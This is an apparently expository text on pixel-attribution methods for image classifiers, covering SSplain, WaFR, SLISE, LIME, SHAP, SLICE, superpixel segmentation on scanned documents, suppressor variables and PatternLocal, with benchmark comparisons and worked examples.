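Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025) designed *SSplain* to produce maps that are both sparse and smooth. They developed it for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies in which the retina's blood vessels become wider and more twisted. The images show white vessels on a black background.

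SSplain looks for a mask of values between 0 and 1 that, when multiplied by the image, still lets the network predict the correct class. It doesn't fit a linear surrogate. A total variation term makes the mask smooth, and a constraint limits how many values are non-zero. Another version uses an L1 constraint, which limits the sum of the values instead. The mask must also be zero wherever the image is black.

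A limit on the number of non-zero values is hard to optimise directly, so Sunger and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into easier steps. In each round, the method adjusts the mask by gradient descent to improve the prediction and the smoothness. It then makes one copy of the mask with only the largest values kept, up to the limit, and another with all values clipped to between 0 and 1. The next round pulls the mask towards both copies.

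The SSplain paper compares its method with nine others, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on 100 retinal images. The network lost more accuracy when SSplain's top-ranked pixels were removed than when the other methods' were, and recovered more when only those pixels were restored. SSplain's maps also kept longer stretches of vessel connected. SSplain took about 30 seconds per explanation, compared with 28 for LIME and 222 for Extremal Perturbation, an earlier mask-based method. SSplain also did best on 500 MNIST digits. On 500 images of clothing, it did best in the restoration test, but two other methods did better in the removal test.

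These tests favour SSplain because removed pixels become black. Removing a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so any method that ranks empty space highly does badly, even if the network depends on that space. Sunger and colleagues treat importance assigned to the background as a fault in the other methods. This makes sense for retinal images if doctors diagnose the disease from the vessels alone, but less so for digits, where empty space can be evidence for the class. SSplain would leave the middle of the handwritten 2 blank regardless of whether the network used that space.

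The limit on non-zero values creates more blanks. Sunger and colleagues allowed non-zero values for at most half of the non-black pixels in the retinal images and a quarter of those in the digits, so at least three quarters of each digit's non-black pixels are blank. When they tightened the limit on the retinal images from 50% to as low as 10%, results got worse on all their measures, so some of the newly blank pixels were evidently useful to the network.

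### Sparse patches and wavelets

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) introduced Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), which fits a sparse linear surrogate. WaFR divides an image into 16 × 16 patches and creates random masks that keep about half of them. It fills each removed patch with that patch's average colour. The surrogate predicts the class logit from the set of patches kept.

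The surrogate has 512 coefficients for 256 patches. Half of them belong to single patches. The other half belong to Haar wavelets, which are positive on one half of a square block of patches and negative on the other, plus one pattern that is constant over the whole image. An L1 penalty applies to all 512, so the fit can represent a small spot with a few patch coefficients and a broad area with a few wavelets. Sparse coefficients therefore don't always produce a sparse map, because one non-zero coefficient for the largest wavelet colours all 256 patches.

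Wavelets reduced the number of masks needed. On two ImageNet classifiers, WaFR with 51 and 46 masks matched the insertion score that patch coefficients alone achieved with 127. (Insertion measures how quickly the class probability recovers as the top-ranked pixels return.) When Danese and colleagues scrambled the patch positions, the wavelet version still needed only 62 and 64 masks, so most of the saving did not depend on which patches were neighbours. The saving is therefore only limited evidence that important areas are spatially coherent.

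Many patches can still tie at zero, which makes it impossible to rank the whole image fully. To help rank them, Danese and colleagues add a second, non-sparse estimate with a weight of 0.15. For each patch, this is the average class probability when the masks keep the patch minus the average when they remove it. In effect, they treat a zero from the sparse fit as missing information about rank, not as proof that the patch has no effect. On ResNet-50, leaving out this estimate lowered the insertion score from 0.717 to 0.689.

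For larger images, WaFR first searches for important regions by removing each of 16 large squares in turn, splitting those with the biggest effects into quarters, and repeating the process on the quarters. It then runs the sparse regression with only 127 masks to rank the rest of the image. In 1.2% of cases on a set of industrial photographs and 1.6% on crops of tissue slides, the regression set every coefficient to zero, so the map would have been completely blank without the non-sparse estimate.

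On whole slides of lymph node tissue, with 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels each, WaFR needed a median of 176 runs of the classifier. Its average AUROC, roughly the probability that a tumour patch ranks above a nearby normal one, was 0.949, compared with 0.778 for KernelSHAP and 0.744 for LIME. The closest competitor, h-Shap, scored 0.922. Its difference from WaFR was not statistically significant, but on one slide h-Shap needed 27,968 runs, compared with 458 for WaFR. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations, located tumours better than WaFR.

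The search can miss redundant evidence. If a slide contains two tumours and either is enough for the classifier to report cancer, removing only one barely changes the score, so both appear unimportant and the search may never examine them closely. Most of the tumour slides had several separate tumour areas. On those slides, WaFR's top-ranked 5% of tissue patches reached an average of 52% of the areas, compared with 14% to 39% for the other masking methods. Some of the missed areas may have had no influence on the classifier, but a pathologist could not safely treat a low-ranked area as healthy.

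## Where the linear approximation holds

A pixel map describes the classifier only on inputs where the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's, and the colours don't show how good that match is. If the software divides the coefficients by the largest one, the strongest pixel is fully saturated even when the surrogate fits almost no images.

The two-pixel example from the previous section shows how bad the fit can be. The network's score was 1 when both pixels were black, −1 when only the first was black, and 0 otherwise. The least-squares map fully colours the second pixel, but the surrogate's predictions are off by 0.5 on all four images.

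### Measures of fit

Researchers measure the fit in several ways:

- **Local accuracy** is the size of the surrogate's error on the explained image. Despite the name, lower is better.
- **Coverage** is the share of images in a dataset on which the surrogate's output is close to the classifier's. Björklund and colleagues count an image as covered if the difference is below 0.1.
- **Weighted R²** compares the surrogate's squared errors with those of a formula that always gives the average output. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate no better than the average.
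- **Stability** is the surrogate's error on the real image most similar to the explained one, so lower is better here too. Some papers use the word for agreement between repeated runs, which is a different property.

In symbols, if f_i is the classifier's output for image i, g_i the surrogate's, π_i the image's weight in the fit and f̄ the weighted average output, then

R² = 1 − Σ π_i (f_i − g_i)² / Σ π_i (f_i − f̄)²

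These measures can disagree. In the two-pixel example, suppose the explained image is the one with both pixels black. As the previous section explained, SLISE can choose coefficients of about 1 and 0, the reverse of the least-squares answer. Rounding them to exactly 1 and 0 and weighting all four images equally gives these results:

| | Least squares | SLISE |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
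| Error on the explained image | 0.5 | 0 |
| Images matched to within 0.1 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| R² | 0.5 | −1 |

SLISE fits three images exactly but misses the fourth by 2, and squaring that error makes its R² worse than a constant prediction's. Least squares has a better R² but doesn't fit any image exactly. The two maps colour different pixels, and the better choice depends on whether the reader wants a formula that is exact for most images or one that is never far off.

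SLISE's centring and KernelSHAP's constraints guarantee zero error on the explained image, so local accuracy in these methods doesn't show how well the surrogate fits anywhere else.

R² also depends on how much the classifier's output varies. If masking parts of an image moves the output only between 0.90 and 0.92, a surrogate that always predicts the average output is never off by more than 0.02, but its R² is 0.

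In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) recommend checking the surrogate's fit separately for every image. They trained networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures, then explained the predictions with LIME and two other methods. LIME's maps come from a surrogate, while the other methods derive theirs directly from the network. They therefore compute the weighted fit for each LIME map and argue that the coefficients of a badly fitting surrogate can't be treated as an explanation. They also keep each superpixel with a probability of 0.7 instead of the usual 0.5, so a typical perturbed copy of an image has 30% of its superpixels masked instead of half.

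### SLISE, LIME and SHAP on digits and jets

In 2023, Björklund and colleagues compared the three methods on EMNIST digits and images of particle jets, running every experiment 100 times. They tried LIME with two sizes of superpixel, and SHAP with masked pixels replaced by either grey or values from other images. They also tested the hybrid that applies SLISE's loss to LIME's masked copies. As baselines, they used a single logistic regression for the whole dataset and a formula with random coefficients.

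The table gives averages, with digits before the slash and jets after it. Agreement between runs is a rank correlation between two runs' coefficients, where 1 means identical rankings. LIME and SHAP used 10,000 altered copies per explanation, except in the last column, where each used its default number of copies.

| | Error on explained image | Coverage | Error on nearest image | Agreement between runs |
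|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLISE | 0 / 0 | 0.700 / 0.399 | 0.049 / 0.143 | 0.664 / 0.997 |
| LIME–SLISE hybrid | 0 / 0 | 0.265 / 0.260 | 0.093 / 0.171 | 0.776 / 0.666 |
| SHAP, grey | 0 / 0 | 0.320 / 0.255 | 0.055 / 0.159 | 0.101 / 0.392 |
| SHAP, other images | 0 / 0 | 0.204 / 0.276 | 0.063 / 0.196 | 0.414 / 0.691 |
| LIME, original superpixels | 0.058 / 0.082 | 0.150 / 0.262 | 0.088 / 0.197 | 0.962 / 0.974 |
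| LIME, small superpixels | 0.271 / 0.178 | 0.160 / 0.244 | 0.300 / 0.270 | 0.758 / 0.809 |
| Single logistic regression | 0.491 / 0.231 | 0.379 / 0.245 | 0.560 / 0.306 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Random coefficients | 0.430 / 0.222 | 0.247 / 0.252 | 0.433 / 0.250 | 0.000 / 0.001 |

SLISE has by far the best coverage, though its formula still fails on 30% of the digits and 60% of the jets. Both versions of LIME cover fewer digits than random coefficients do. LIME's maps can still be useful, because its formula describes the effect of keeping or replacing parts of one image, and few people would apply it to a different digit. SLISE's loss directly rewards fitting as many images as possible. The hybrid uses the same loss but covers only 27% of the digits, so SLISE's advantage evidently also depends on fitting to real images with separate pixels as variables.

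The errors appear to be differences in probability, which makes coverage easier when the network is confident. If the network gives a digit a probability of 0.01 and the surrogate gives it 0.05, the digit counts as covered, but the logits differ by about 1.65, nearly three times the tolerance that SLISE used for the digits.

For digits, SLISE's average error on the nearest image was 0.049 and grey SHAP's was 0.055. Errors varied by about 0.1 from case to case for both methods, so this gap is weak evidence that SLISE is more accurate. The evidence that SLISE outperforms LIME with small superpixels is much stronger.

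SLISE's agreement between runs was poor for digits, at 0.664. It generates no artificial images, but its search can start from small random subsets of the data, so different runs can finish with different coefficients. Björklund and colleagues attribute the low score to having too few images for the number of pixels. They also used penalties ten times as strong for jets, which may have helped SLISE reach 0.997 on that dataset. The original LIME did well on both datasets, but all the pixels in a superpixel share one coefficient, and Björklund and colleagues warn that this makes its score hard to compare with the others.

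High agreement isn't evidence of a good fit. The single logistic regression has perfect agreement because it gives the same coefficients every time, but its estimate of the network's output for the explained digit is off by 0.49 on average.

### The inversion test

Björklund and colleagues also tested whether each map ranks highest the pixels that most affect the network's prediction. They inverted pixels, turning black to white and white to black, and recorded how much the prediction changed. They combined increases and decreases so that a random ranking would average zero.

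SLISE did better than the other methods on jets but only about as well on digits. The single logistic regression found pixels that matter in general but couldn't adapt to individual images. Results for LIME and SHAP depended on the superpixel size and the replacement value.

Inversion creates unnatural images, and Björklund and colleagues had ruled it out as a replacement value for LIME and SHAP on jets because it didn't suit those images. The test is reasonable evidence that SLISE found pixels the network is sensitive to, but weaker evidence about how the network classifies real jets.

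### Digits outside the subset

A coverage figure gives only a percentage, but SLISE also returns the subset S of images that the formula fits, so an analyst can see where it works and fails. In their 2019 paper, Björklund and colleagues plotted the surrogate's output against the network's for each digit in the dataset. The digits in S form a band along the diagonal, from 2s that both the network and the surrogate score highly to digits that both score low. The 1 and the 8 mentioned earlier are in this band, with probabilities of 0.043 and 0.188 of being a 2. An analyst can therefore use the formula to explain why the network rates the 8 as more likely than the 1 to be a 2.

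Outside the band, the formula is wrong by more than the tolerance. Björklund and colleagues found that it worked especially badly for 2s shaped like a Z and 6s shaped like an L. An L-shaped 6 has ink along the bottom and little in the middle, so the surrogate probably scores it too high. The Z-shaped 2s matter more for reading the map, because a reader could easily take a map labelled "why this is a 2" to explain 2s in general. For a Z-shaped 2, the purple band and orange patch may have little to do with the network's answer.

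To tell whether the formula fits a new digit, the analyst has to run the network on it and compare the network's output with the formula's.

### Changing the tolerance

Björklund and colleagues made a series of maps for one handwritten 2, lowering the tolerance ε from 0.64 to 0.02. As the subset shrank, the maps emphasized slightly different regions.

The 2019 paper rescales the logits so that the middle 90% of them lie roughly between −0.5 and 0.5. A tolerance of 0.64 therefore allows an error of nearly two thirds of that range, while 0.02 allows only 2%. With a large tolerance, the map shows which pixels roughly separate 2s from other digits, given that the formula must be exact for this 2. With a small tolerance, it shows the formula that almost exactly reproduces the network's scores for this 2 and the other images that happen to follow the same rule.

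A closer fit on fewer images isn't necessarily better. Björklund and colleagues warn that small subsets can lead to overfitting, where the formula picks up peculiarities of the images in S. With 672 coefficients and no penalty, a linear formula can usually match 672 other images exactly, whatever the network's outputs for them, so a perfect fit to a subset that small would give no information about the network.

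The L1 penalty limits this problem but makes maps with different tolerances harder to compare. Each image in S lowers the loss by up to ε², which falls from 0.41 to 0.0004 when ε is reduced from 0.64 to 0.02. If the analyst doesn't also weaken the penalty, it becomes about a thousand times stronger relative to the reward for fitting an image. Part of the change in the map could then come from the penalty instead of the smaller neighbourhood.

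### Changing the comparison set

The comparison a map shows also depends on the images given to SLISE. The map made with all ten digits shows what separates this 2 from everything else, while the map made with only 2s and 3s shows what separates it from a 3.

Neither map is more correct. Someone who wants to know why the network confuses 2s with 3s needs the narrower map, because some of the general map's coefficients are there to distinguish 2s from 1s and 7s. But the narrower formula was fitted only to 2s and 3s, so high coverage on those digits is no reason to expect it to work on 6s or 7s. A coverage figure is useful only when reported with the set of images it refers to.

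Björklund and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage of using real data. An analyst can also give SLISE newly collected images without labelling them. However, the map can change even if the network has not.

### LIME maps that change between runs

LIME runs on the same image can differ enough to reverse the sign of a superpixel's weight. *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) shows an example in which the Inception network labels a photograph as an Egyptian cat. LIME marked some superpixels as supporting that label in one run and opposing it in another.

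A superpixel's coefficient is most likely to change sign between runs when it is small compared with its random variation. Suppose a coefficient would settle at 0.01 with unlimited perturbed copies of the image, but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the variation follows a bell curve, the coefficient will be negative in about 31% of runs. The standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of copies, so using 16 times as many reduces it to 0.005 and the share of negative runs to about 2%.

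Bora and colleagues measure sign changes with entropy. If p is the probability that a superpixel's coefficient is positive, its sign entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

The entropy is 0 if the sign never changes, 1 if positive and negative are equally likely, and 0.89 in the example above with fewer copies. They combine the average entropy with a measure of how similar the rankings are between runs. The ranking measure is weighted heavily towards the top of the list, and with their settings, 80% of the weight is on whether two runs agree about the most important superpixel.

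The SLICE method changes LIME in two ways. It fits 10,000 ridge regressions to random resamples of the masked copies, removes any superpixel whose coefficient doesn't have a consistent sign, and repeats this with the rest. It also blurs superpixels slightly instead of blacking them out. For each pair of image and network, it chooses the amount of blur that gives the highest adjusted R², which is R² with a penalty for the number of variables.

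Bora and colleagues tested SLICE on 50 photographs from each of two datasets, using two networks and 20 runs for each combination. SLICE was significantly more consistent than LIME and BayLIME, a variant that starts from prior estimates of which regions matter. Blurring alone improved consistency more than removing unstable superpixels did, and doing both worked best.

SLICE also did better when Bora and colleagues removed or restored superpixels in order of importance and tracked the class probability. They estimated that LIME's ranking had a 32% to 57% chance of moving the probability in the wrong direction on average, compared with at most 5.5% for SLICE. But the median improvements were tiny, at 0.01 or less. SLICE's advantage may also partly reflect the test's use of blur to remove superpixels, because SLICE fits its surrogate to blurred copies, whereas the LIME coefficients came from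 blacked-out ones.

Choosing the blur by R² improves the fit because it moves the copies closer to the original, where the network's response is closer to linear. But the coefficients then measure the effect of a region losing some fine detail, which can be quite different from the effect of the region disappearing. Removing unstable superpixels also adds another kind of blank to the map, for regions where the method couldn't determine the direction of the effect.

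SLICE took 89 seconds per image with Inception, compared with 19 for LIME. Given 89 seconds, LIME could process more than four times as many copies of the image, which would roughly halve its sampling noise. Comparing the two methods at equal running times would better show how much SLICE's new steps contribute.

### Choices that more samples don't fix

More copies stabilize LIME's coefficients, but their values still depend on the analyst's choices, including how the image is segmented. In an earlier example, a classifier needed three superpixels and each got a coefficient of ¼. *What does LIME really see in images?* shows that when a classifier detects a shape and the segmentation splits that shape among p superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). For the same classifier and image, each coefficient is about 1 if the shape falls in one superpixel but about 1/16 if it is split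 among five.

The choice of variables can reverse the sign of a coefficient. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

A map can therefore be highly repeatable and still miss the feature that matters. In tests by Lindl and colleagues, default LIME gave more repeatable rankings than either inpainting method but did not rank the sticking plaster first.

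### Superpixels on scanned documents

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, studied how much the choice of regions matters. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned documents into 16 types on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 pages. They then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confuses.

They compared two standard superpixel methods with regions designed for documents. The standard methods were quickshift, LIME's default, and SLIC, which groups pixels into compact clusters by colour and position. The document regions were boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the text, a regular grid, or both. LIME blacked out the masked regions and used between 100 and 8,000 copies of each image.

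The table shows most of the results. A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score, because restoring the top-ranked regions raises the class probability quickly and removing them lowers it quickly.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
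| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone did best on both insertion and deletion, and a plain 4 × 4 grid gave the most repeatable rankings. Much of the difference in agreement comes from the number of regions. Combining the text boxes with increasingly fine grids steadily reduced agreement, and segmentations with fewer regions needed fewer copies to give stable results. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* gives one reason, which is that the classifier's outputs vary less from copy to copy as the number of superpixels rises from 50 to 200. The regression then has less variation to fit. This part of the problem is sampling noise, which more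 copies would reduce.

R² was a poor guide to the quality of the ranking. Text boxes with one background region had the highest R², 0.571, but the worst deletion score and the second-worst insertion score. Quickshift had a higher R² than SLIC but much lower agreement between runs. Even the surrogate with the highest R² left 43% of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained, so none of these maps comes from a close fit.

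Insertion scores are also hard to compare when the background is treated differently. Adding one region for the rest of the page to the same text boxes cut the score from 0.764 to 0.179. When only the boxes are regions, the background may stay visible throughout. The test would then start from a page that still has its margins and ruled lines, which could raise the score. A map made from text boxes alone also can't assign any importance to those lines.

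Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on this collection often use the identification codes printed on the pages as a shortcut, because particular codes go with particular document types. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents, and in 15 of them the text-box map ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, and the lowest was 71.

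Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 documents because the text-box map had ranked the code first, so the count can't show how often SLIC would find a code that the text boxes missed. It does show how easily an analyst using SLIC could overlook a likely shortcut. A code is small, and SLIC tends to merge it with the surrounding paper. More copies would make the merged region's coefficient more precise, but they couldn't show how much of it comes from the code.

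## Why a coloured pixel may carry no information about the class

The identification codes on those scanned pages were associated with the type of document, but a classifier can also depend heavily on a pixel that has no connection with the class. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. It improves prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. A surrogate that matches the classifier perfectly will colour such a pixel.

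### Cancelling out the light

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into two classes, z = 1 and z = −1, using two pixels, with brightness measured from the average. The first pixel is on the object and is brighter in class 1, but it also varies with the lighting, η. The second is on a plain background and records only the lighting:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

If the lighting is unrelated to the class, the second pixel carries no information about the class on its own. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so a classifier that gives the two pixels weights of 1 and −1 recovers the class exactly.

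| Photograph | x₁ (object) | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, bright light | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Class 1, dim light | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Class −1, bright light | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Class −1, dim light | −3 | −2 | −1 |

No threshold on x₁ alone separates the classes, because the object is darker in the second photograph than in the third. The background takes the same two values in both classes.

A raw-value map colours the two pixels equally strongly, purple for the object and orange for the background. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that bright backgrounds are typical of class −1. A keep-or-replace map can be even more confusing. With a replacement value of 0, the coefficients for the second photograph are −1 for the object and 2 for the background, so the object appears to oppose the correct class and the background appears to support it.

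*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that suppressors are widespread in real data. Its suggested examples for images are lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the one being classified. Its medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

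A pixel map can colour a suppressor the same way it colours a shortcut, such as a watermark that appears mainly on one class of photograph.

### From weights to patterns

The problem became prominent in brain imaging, where researchers had been reading the weights of linear classifiers as maps of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place. They proposed converting the weights into what they call an activation pattern. For a classifier with output ŝ = wᵀx, the pattern's value for variable j is

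a_j = Cov(x_j, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

The weights determine how the pixels are combined to get the score. The pattern gives, for each pixel, the slope of the line that best predicts that pixel from the score, which is how much the pixel tends to change as the score changes.

In the example, the output is z, with variance 1. The lighting is independent of z, so x₁ has covariance Var(z) = 1 with the output and x₂ has covariance 0. The weights (1, −1) therefore become the pattern (1, 0), and the background pixel is no longer coloured.

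A suppressor can also have a larger weight than the informative variable. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class averages differ only in the first variable, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, compared with 0.04 for the second. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92, but it must give the second variable twice the weight of the first. Both weights are positive, so a negative weight doesn't reliably identify a suppressor. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

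Haufe and colleagues then simulated recordings on an 8 × 8 grid, which can be drawn like a small image. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, and made up 60% of the data, while the signal made up 10%. They trained logistic regressions on 100 such datasets and compared several maps with the true signal.

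| Map | Correlation with the true signal |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each position with the class | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each position with the class | 0.96–0.99 |
| Patterns from all three classifiers | 0.96–0.99 |

All three sets of weights were large in the upper right corner, where there was no class signal. They were also consistent from one dataset to the next, so repeating the analysis would not have exposed the error. The L1 penalty did not solve the problem, because a sparse classifier still puts weight on the suppressor if cancelling the noise improves its predictions enough.

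The bottom two rows of the table also show a drawback of patterns. Haufe and colleagues prove that for a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to each variable's covariance with the class label, which anyone with the labelled data could compute without a classifier. In the simulation, three classifiers with very different weights had nearly identical patterns. This makes patterns stable, but they may not show how one classifier differs from another.

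### Gradients, LIME and pixel flipping

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular explanation methods do in a more general version of the two-variable problem. The first variable is the class, z = ±1, plus noise with standard deviation s₁. The second is only noise, with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have a correlation of c. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

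w₁ = α and w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂

where α scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The second weight is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated. With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than the variable that carries the class.

The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, so a gradient map colours the suppressor. A LIME map does too, because a linear surrogate fitted to a linear classifier recovers coefficients proportional to the weights. The surrogate is accurate in this case, and the suppressor appears in the map because the classifier's output depends on it.

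Pixel flipping is a kind of deletion test. In this analysis, we remove a variable by setting its weight to zero and measure the increase in average squared error. For the suppressor, the increase is α²c²s₁², or about 0.25 with the values above, compared with 1.02 for the informative variable. A map that left the suppressor blank would therefore score lower. The deletion and inversion tests in earlier sections can have the same bias, so a good result on them doesn't show that the highlighted pixels are related to the class.

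Conditional Shapley values don't solve the problem either, even though they account for correlations in the data. Adding the suppressor first changes nothing, but adding it after x₁ helps remove the noise, so its average effect over the two orders is usually not zero. The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero include the activation pattern and a plot of the classifier's average output at each value of one variable. Both relate one variable at a time to the output, using the distribution of real data.

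Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested the methods on 8 × 8 images with the same corner layout as Haufe and colleagues' simulation. They scored each map by AUROC, here the probability that a pixel with class signal ranks above one without it. Even when the classifier was almost perfectly accurate, LIME's median score levelled off at about 0.6 (chance is 0.5), while the activation pattern's score approached 1. The images contain a strong distractor by design, and the researchers don't claim that LIME would do as badly on other data.

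### How PatternLocal works

The activation pattern was designed for linear classifiers. In 2025, Gjølbye and colleagues extended it to non-linear ones with PatternLocal, which adds a second regression to an ordinary surrogate explanation:

1. Fit a linear surrogate around the explained image with LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient method. Call its coefficients w.
2. Take real images from the training data and describe them with the surrogate's variables, such as pixels or superpixels.
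3. Calculate the surrogate's output for each real image, ỹ = wᵀx.
4. Give more weight to real images that are closer to the explained one.
5. Regress each variable on ỹ using those weights. The slopes make up the new map.

With a ridge penalty of strength λ, the slope for variable j is

a_j = Cov(x_j, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where the covariance and variance use the closeness weights. The denominator is the same for every variable, so the ridge penalty only fades the whole map and makes no difference once the software rescales the colours. An L1 penalty can set individual slopes to zero. PatternLocal uses the surrogate's output instead of the true label because regressing on the label would explain the task instead of the classifier.

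Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three variables, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The signals s₁ and s₂ are independent, each with a variance of 1, and d is independent noise. The class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. A suitable score is

f(x) = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

Substituting the definitions gives f = s₁s₂, so the noise cancels and x₃ is a suppressor. The gradient is (x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃), which simplifies to (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂).

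At an input where s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the gradient's coefficients are therefore (1, 3, 2). The suppressor has twice the coefficient of x₁. The surrogate's output, leaving out the constant, is

ỹ = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ = s₁ + 3s₂

This output does not contain d, so its covariance with x₃ is zero. Its covariances with x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 3, and its variance is 10. Without a penalty, the new coefficients are (0.1, 0.3, 0). The same cancellation happens at every input, because the gradient always satisfies w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. In a simulation with 2,500 points, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

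The exact zero depends on using covariances from the whole dataset, as Gjølbye and colleagues do in their derivation. Giving nearby points more weight changes the covariances. If d also has a variance of 1 and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the pattern at this input is proportional to (2, 4, 1), so the suppressor gets a quarter of the largest coefficient. In a very small neighbourhood, the three variables become almost uncorrelated and the pattern returns to the original coefficients. A wide neighbourhood removes suppressors better, but makes the pattern less specific to the image.

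### Tetrominoes and artificial lesions

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of images with known important pixels. They used 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels for each version of the task. The images contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, in one of three arrangements:

- **Fixed shapes.** One class has a T near the top left, and the other has an L near the bottom right.
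- **Sign combinations.** Every image has both shapes, each either positive or negative. The class depends on whether their signs match.
- **Moving shapes.** The T or L can appear anywhere, rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees.

The background noise is either independent at every pixel or smoothed so that nearby pixels have similar noise. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a model can then use a background pixel to estimate some of the noise in a nearby pixel of the shape.

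All the classifiers were at least 90% accurate. Gjølbye and colleagues scored each map by its earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the colour would have to move to match the true shape, as a fraction of the greatest distance between two pixels. They also scored it by its importance mass error, which is the share of the colour that lies outside the shape.

PatternLocal clearly did best on the sign combinations with both kinds of noise, and on the moving shapes with independent noise. On moving shapes with smoothed noise, it still beat the other explanation methods, but two simple edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, matched or beat it. These filters find sharp changes in brightness without using the classifier. They do well here because the shapes have sharper edges than the smooth background. A map can therefore score high on this task by finding the shape, even if it carries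 no information about the classifier.

A follow-up test on 8 × 8 images linked PatternLocal's advantage more directly to suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues kept the signal strength constant and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. The other methods got worse, while PatternLocal's scores stayed about the same.

However, each method's settings were chosen by comparing its maps with the true shapes on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had three tuned settings plus LIME's neighbourhood width, while LIME alone had only the width. Someone explaining a real network has no true map to tune against, so PatternLocal may do less well in practice.

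The second benchmark used brain scans of 128 × 128 pixels with three to five artificial lesions each, and the classifier had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. PatternLocal and LIME both used superpixels. The table shows some of the results, first for the whole map and then only for parts with an importance above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Lower values are better throughout.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Colour outside lesions, whole map | Distance, strongest parts | Colour outside lesions, strongest parts |
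|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 95% | 0.276 | 100% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

Over the whole map, PatternLocal did barely better than LIME and worse than the gradient methods and edge filters. In the strongest parts of the map, it had the lowest distance, but integrated gradients put much less colour outside the lesions on average, with results that varied widely between scans. PatternLocal highlighted an average of 2.5 superpixels per scan, compared with LIME's 4.5.

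Gjølbye and colleagues consider the second comparison more realistic because people often look only at the most important regions. That is reasonable for a display of the top few superpixels, but not for a full signed map, where the moderately coloured regions matter too. Even in the strongest regions, 83% of PatternLocal's colour was outside the lesions, partly because superpixels don't follow the lesions' outlines.

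PatternLocal also needs real images similar to the one being explained. Like SLISE, it needs each variable to mean roughly the same thing in all of these images, as in brain scans taken from a standard angle.

### Two meanings of "important"

Whether a coloured suppressor is a mistake depends on what "important" means. In their benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues distinguish variables that influence the model from variables that are statistically related to the class. In the lighting example, both pixels influence the classifier, but only the object pixel is related to the class. Colouring the background pixel is therefore correct if "important" means influencing the model, but a false positive if it means being statistically related to the class.

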